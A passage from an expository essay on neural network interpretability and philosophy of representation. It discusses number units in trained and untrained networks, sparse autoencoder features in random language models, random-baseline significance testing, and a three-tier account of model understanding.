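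Learning connected the rat's state to the lever, but training this network seems to have done more than connect existing units to the right answers. In the last layer before the output, only 2.9 per cent of the units that had responded selectively to number still preferred the same number after training. Accuracy did not fall when Mistry and colleagues disconnected these units, but it fell to 25 per cent when they disconnected all the others.

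So training had mostly built new indicators or changed old ones, as it can in the small network that sorts birds. This counts against the simpler view that learning only selects among existing indicators, but not against the claim that learning gives states functions. The experiment doesn't show exactly which units the network relied on, because the disconnected majority included many units that were not selective for number.

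Training can make a network's internal states better indicators of something the network wasn't trained to indicate. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained AlexNet with one that had learned to classify photographs. Number units made up 7.7 per cent of the studied layer in the untrained network and 5.7 per cent in the trained one. A decoder could tell which of two pictures had more dots 84.5 per cent of the time from the untrained network's activations and 85.4 per cent of the time from the trained network's.

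The trained and untrained networks differed when number and proportion conflicted. For example, a picture in which three of four dots are white has a higher proportion of white dots than one in which five of ten are white, but fewer white dots. Given two such pictures, Cho and colleagues' decoder identified the one with the higher proportion 60.6 per cent of the time with the trained network, but did no better than chance with the untrained one. Across 12 network designs, training made the activations for number and for proportion more distinct.

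Nobody had trained these networks to judge number or proportion. The improvement may be a side effect of learning to recognise objects, in which case the states became better indicators of number without acquiring the function of indicating it. Training may instead have favoured these states because information about number helped the network recognise objects. Comparing the networks before and after training can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows that training changed a state but not why the change lasted. Researchers would also need to show that the change made the network better at the task it was trained on.

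### Features in random language models

Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models, applying sparse autoencoders to trained models of various sizes and to versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature, and they tested how well the description predicted which text would activate the feature. This is a standard way of checking whether a feature corresponds to something people can understand.

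The random versions often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially with larger models. The random models could not write sensible text, so their features were not helping them to do so. Heap and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the text already contains the structure and random weights largely preserve it.

The features did differ in a way that the standard scores do not measure. In the random models they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" could come from a random network, but one that responds to many different descriptions of the same bridge is much more likely to come from training.

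*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making the comparison with random networks routine. (The title alludes to a brain scan in which careless statistics found signs of activity in a dead fish.) Researchers would apply their method to the real network and to a number of randomised ones, B, and then calculate

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

where k is how many of the randomised networks scored at least as well as the real one. If 4 out of 99 did, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A low value means that a random network would rarely have produced such a good score. It does not show that the real network uses what the researchers found.

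Comparisons with the brain need the same check against untrained networks. Some researchers have reported that untrained networks match activity in the visual cortex as well as trained ones do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result to the choice of normalisation method, and finds that the trained network does better under a method fixed in advance. The match that Xu and colleagues found would be stronger evidence about learning if a language model with random weights did clearly worse on the same scans. Their main comparisons were with simpler word representations, which were also learned from text.

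### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings about internal states to argue that understanding comes in three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when a single feature connects the many ways something can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features in ways that reflect facts, such as linking Michael Jordan to basketball, and keeps track of how things change. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a rule that connects them.

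Their evidence for the lowest tier includes the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to different descriptions of the bridge, but a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would too. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it fully, and that other bridges and landmarks activated it weakly at most. When they increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge constantly. For example, when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories, it named the Golden Gate Bridge.

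These tests address correlation and use, though the second involves steering and shares its limitations. For function, Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because this helps it predict text, and that it would never learn a distinction that never helped. This is close to Dretske's idea of recruitment. The studies of untrained networks show that a model might contain a distinction without having learned it, so the argument needs evidence that training produced or strengthened the feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature provides some evidence because it responds to a range of descriptions, whereas features in random models tend to respond to particular tokens.

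Other features are harder to interpret. One responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and researchers describe it as a feature for transit infrastructure. Its response to wormholes could be a mistake, or it could be correct if the feature stands for ways of getting from one place to another. Increasing the feature's activation would not show which interpretation is right, because both predict that the network would mention tunnels more often.

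Their evidence of principled understanding includes networks that at first seem only to memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly do well on new ones. A network learning to add might get every sum in its training set right long before it can add any others. When it can, measures of its internal complexity often fall, as they would if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

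Beckmann and Queloz don't think that these tiers make models similar to people. They consider models' understanding radically different from ours because a model may use several different mechanisms in parallel for the same task. They would rather investigate how such systems work than keep asking whether or not they understand.

Beckmann and Queloz's lowest tier, however, requires less than many philosophers require for having a concept. A model could reach it with a feature that brings together every description of the bridge, even before connecting that feature to any fact. Evans's Generality Constraint ties concepts to the thoughts in which a thinker can combine them, so by his standard a model that could do no more than this would not yet have a concept of the bridge. It would also need at least some of what Beckmann and Queloz place in the second tier.
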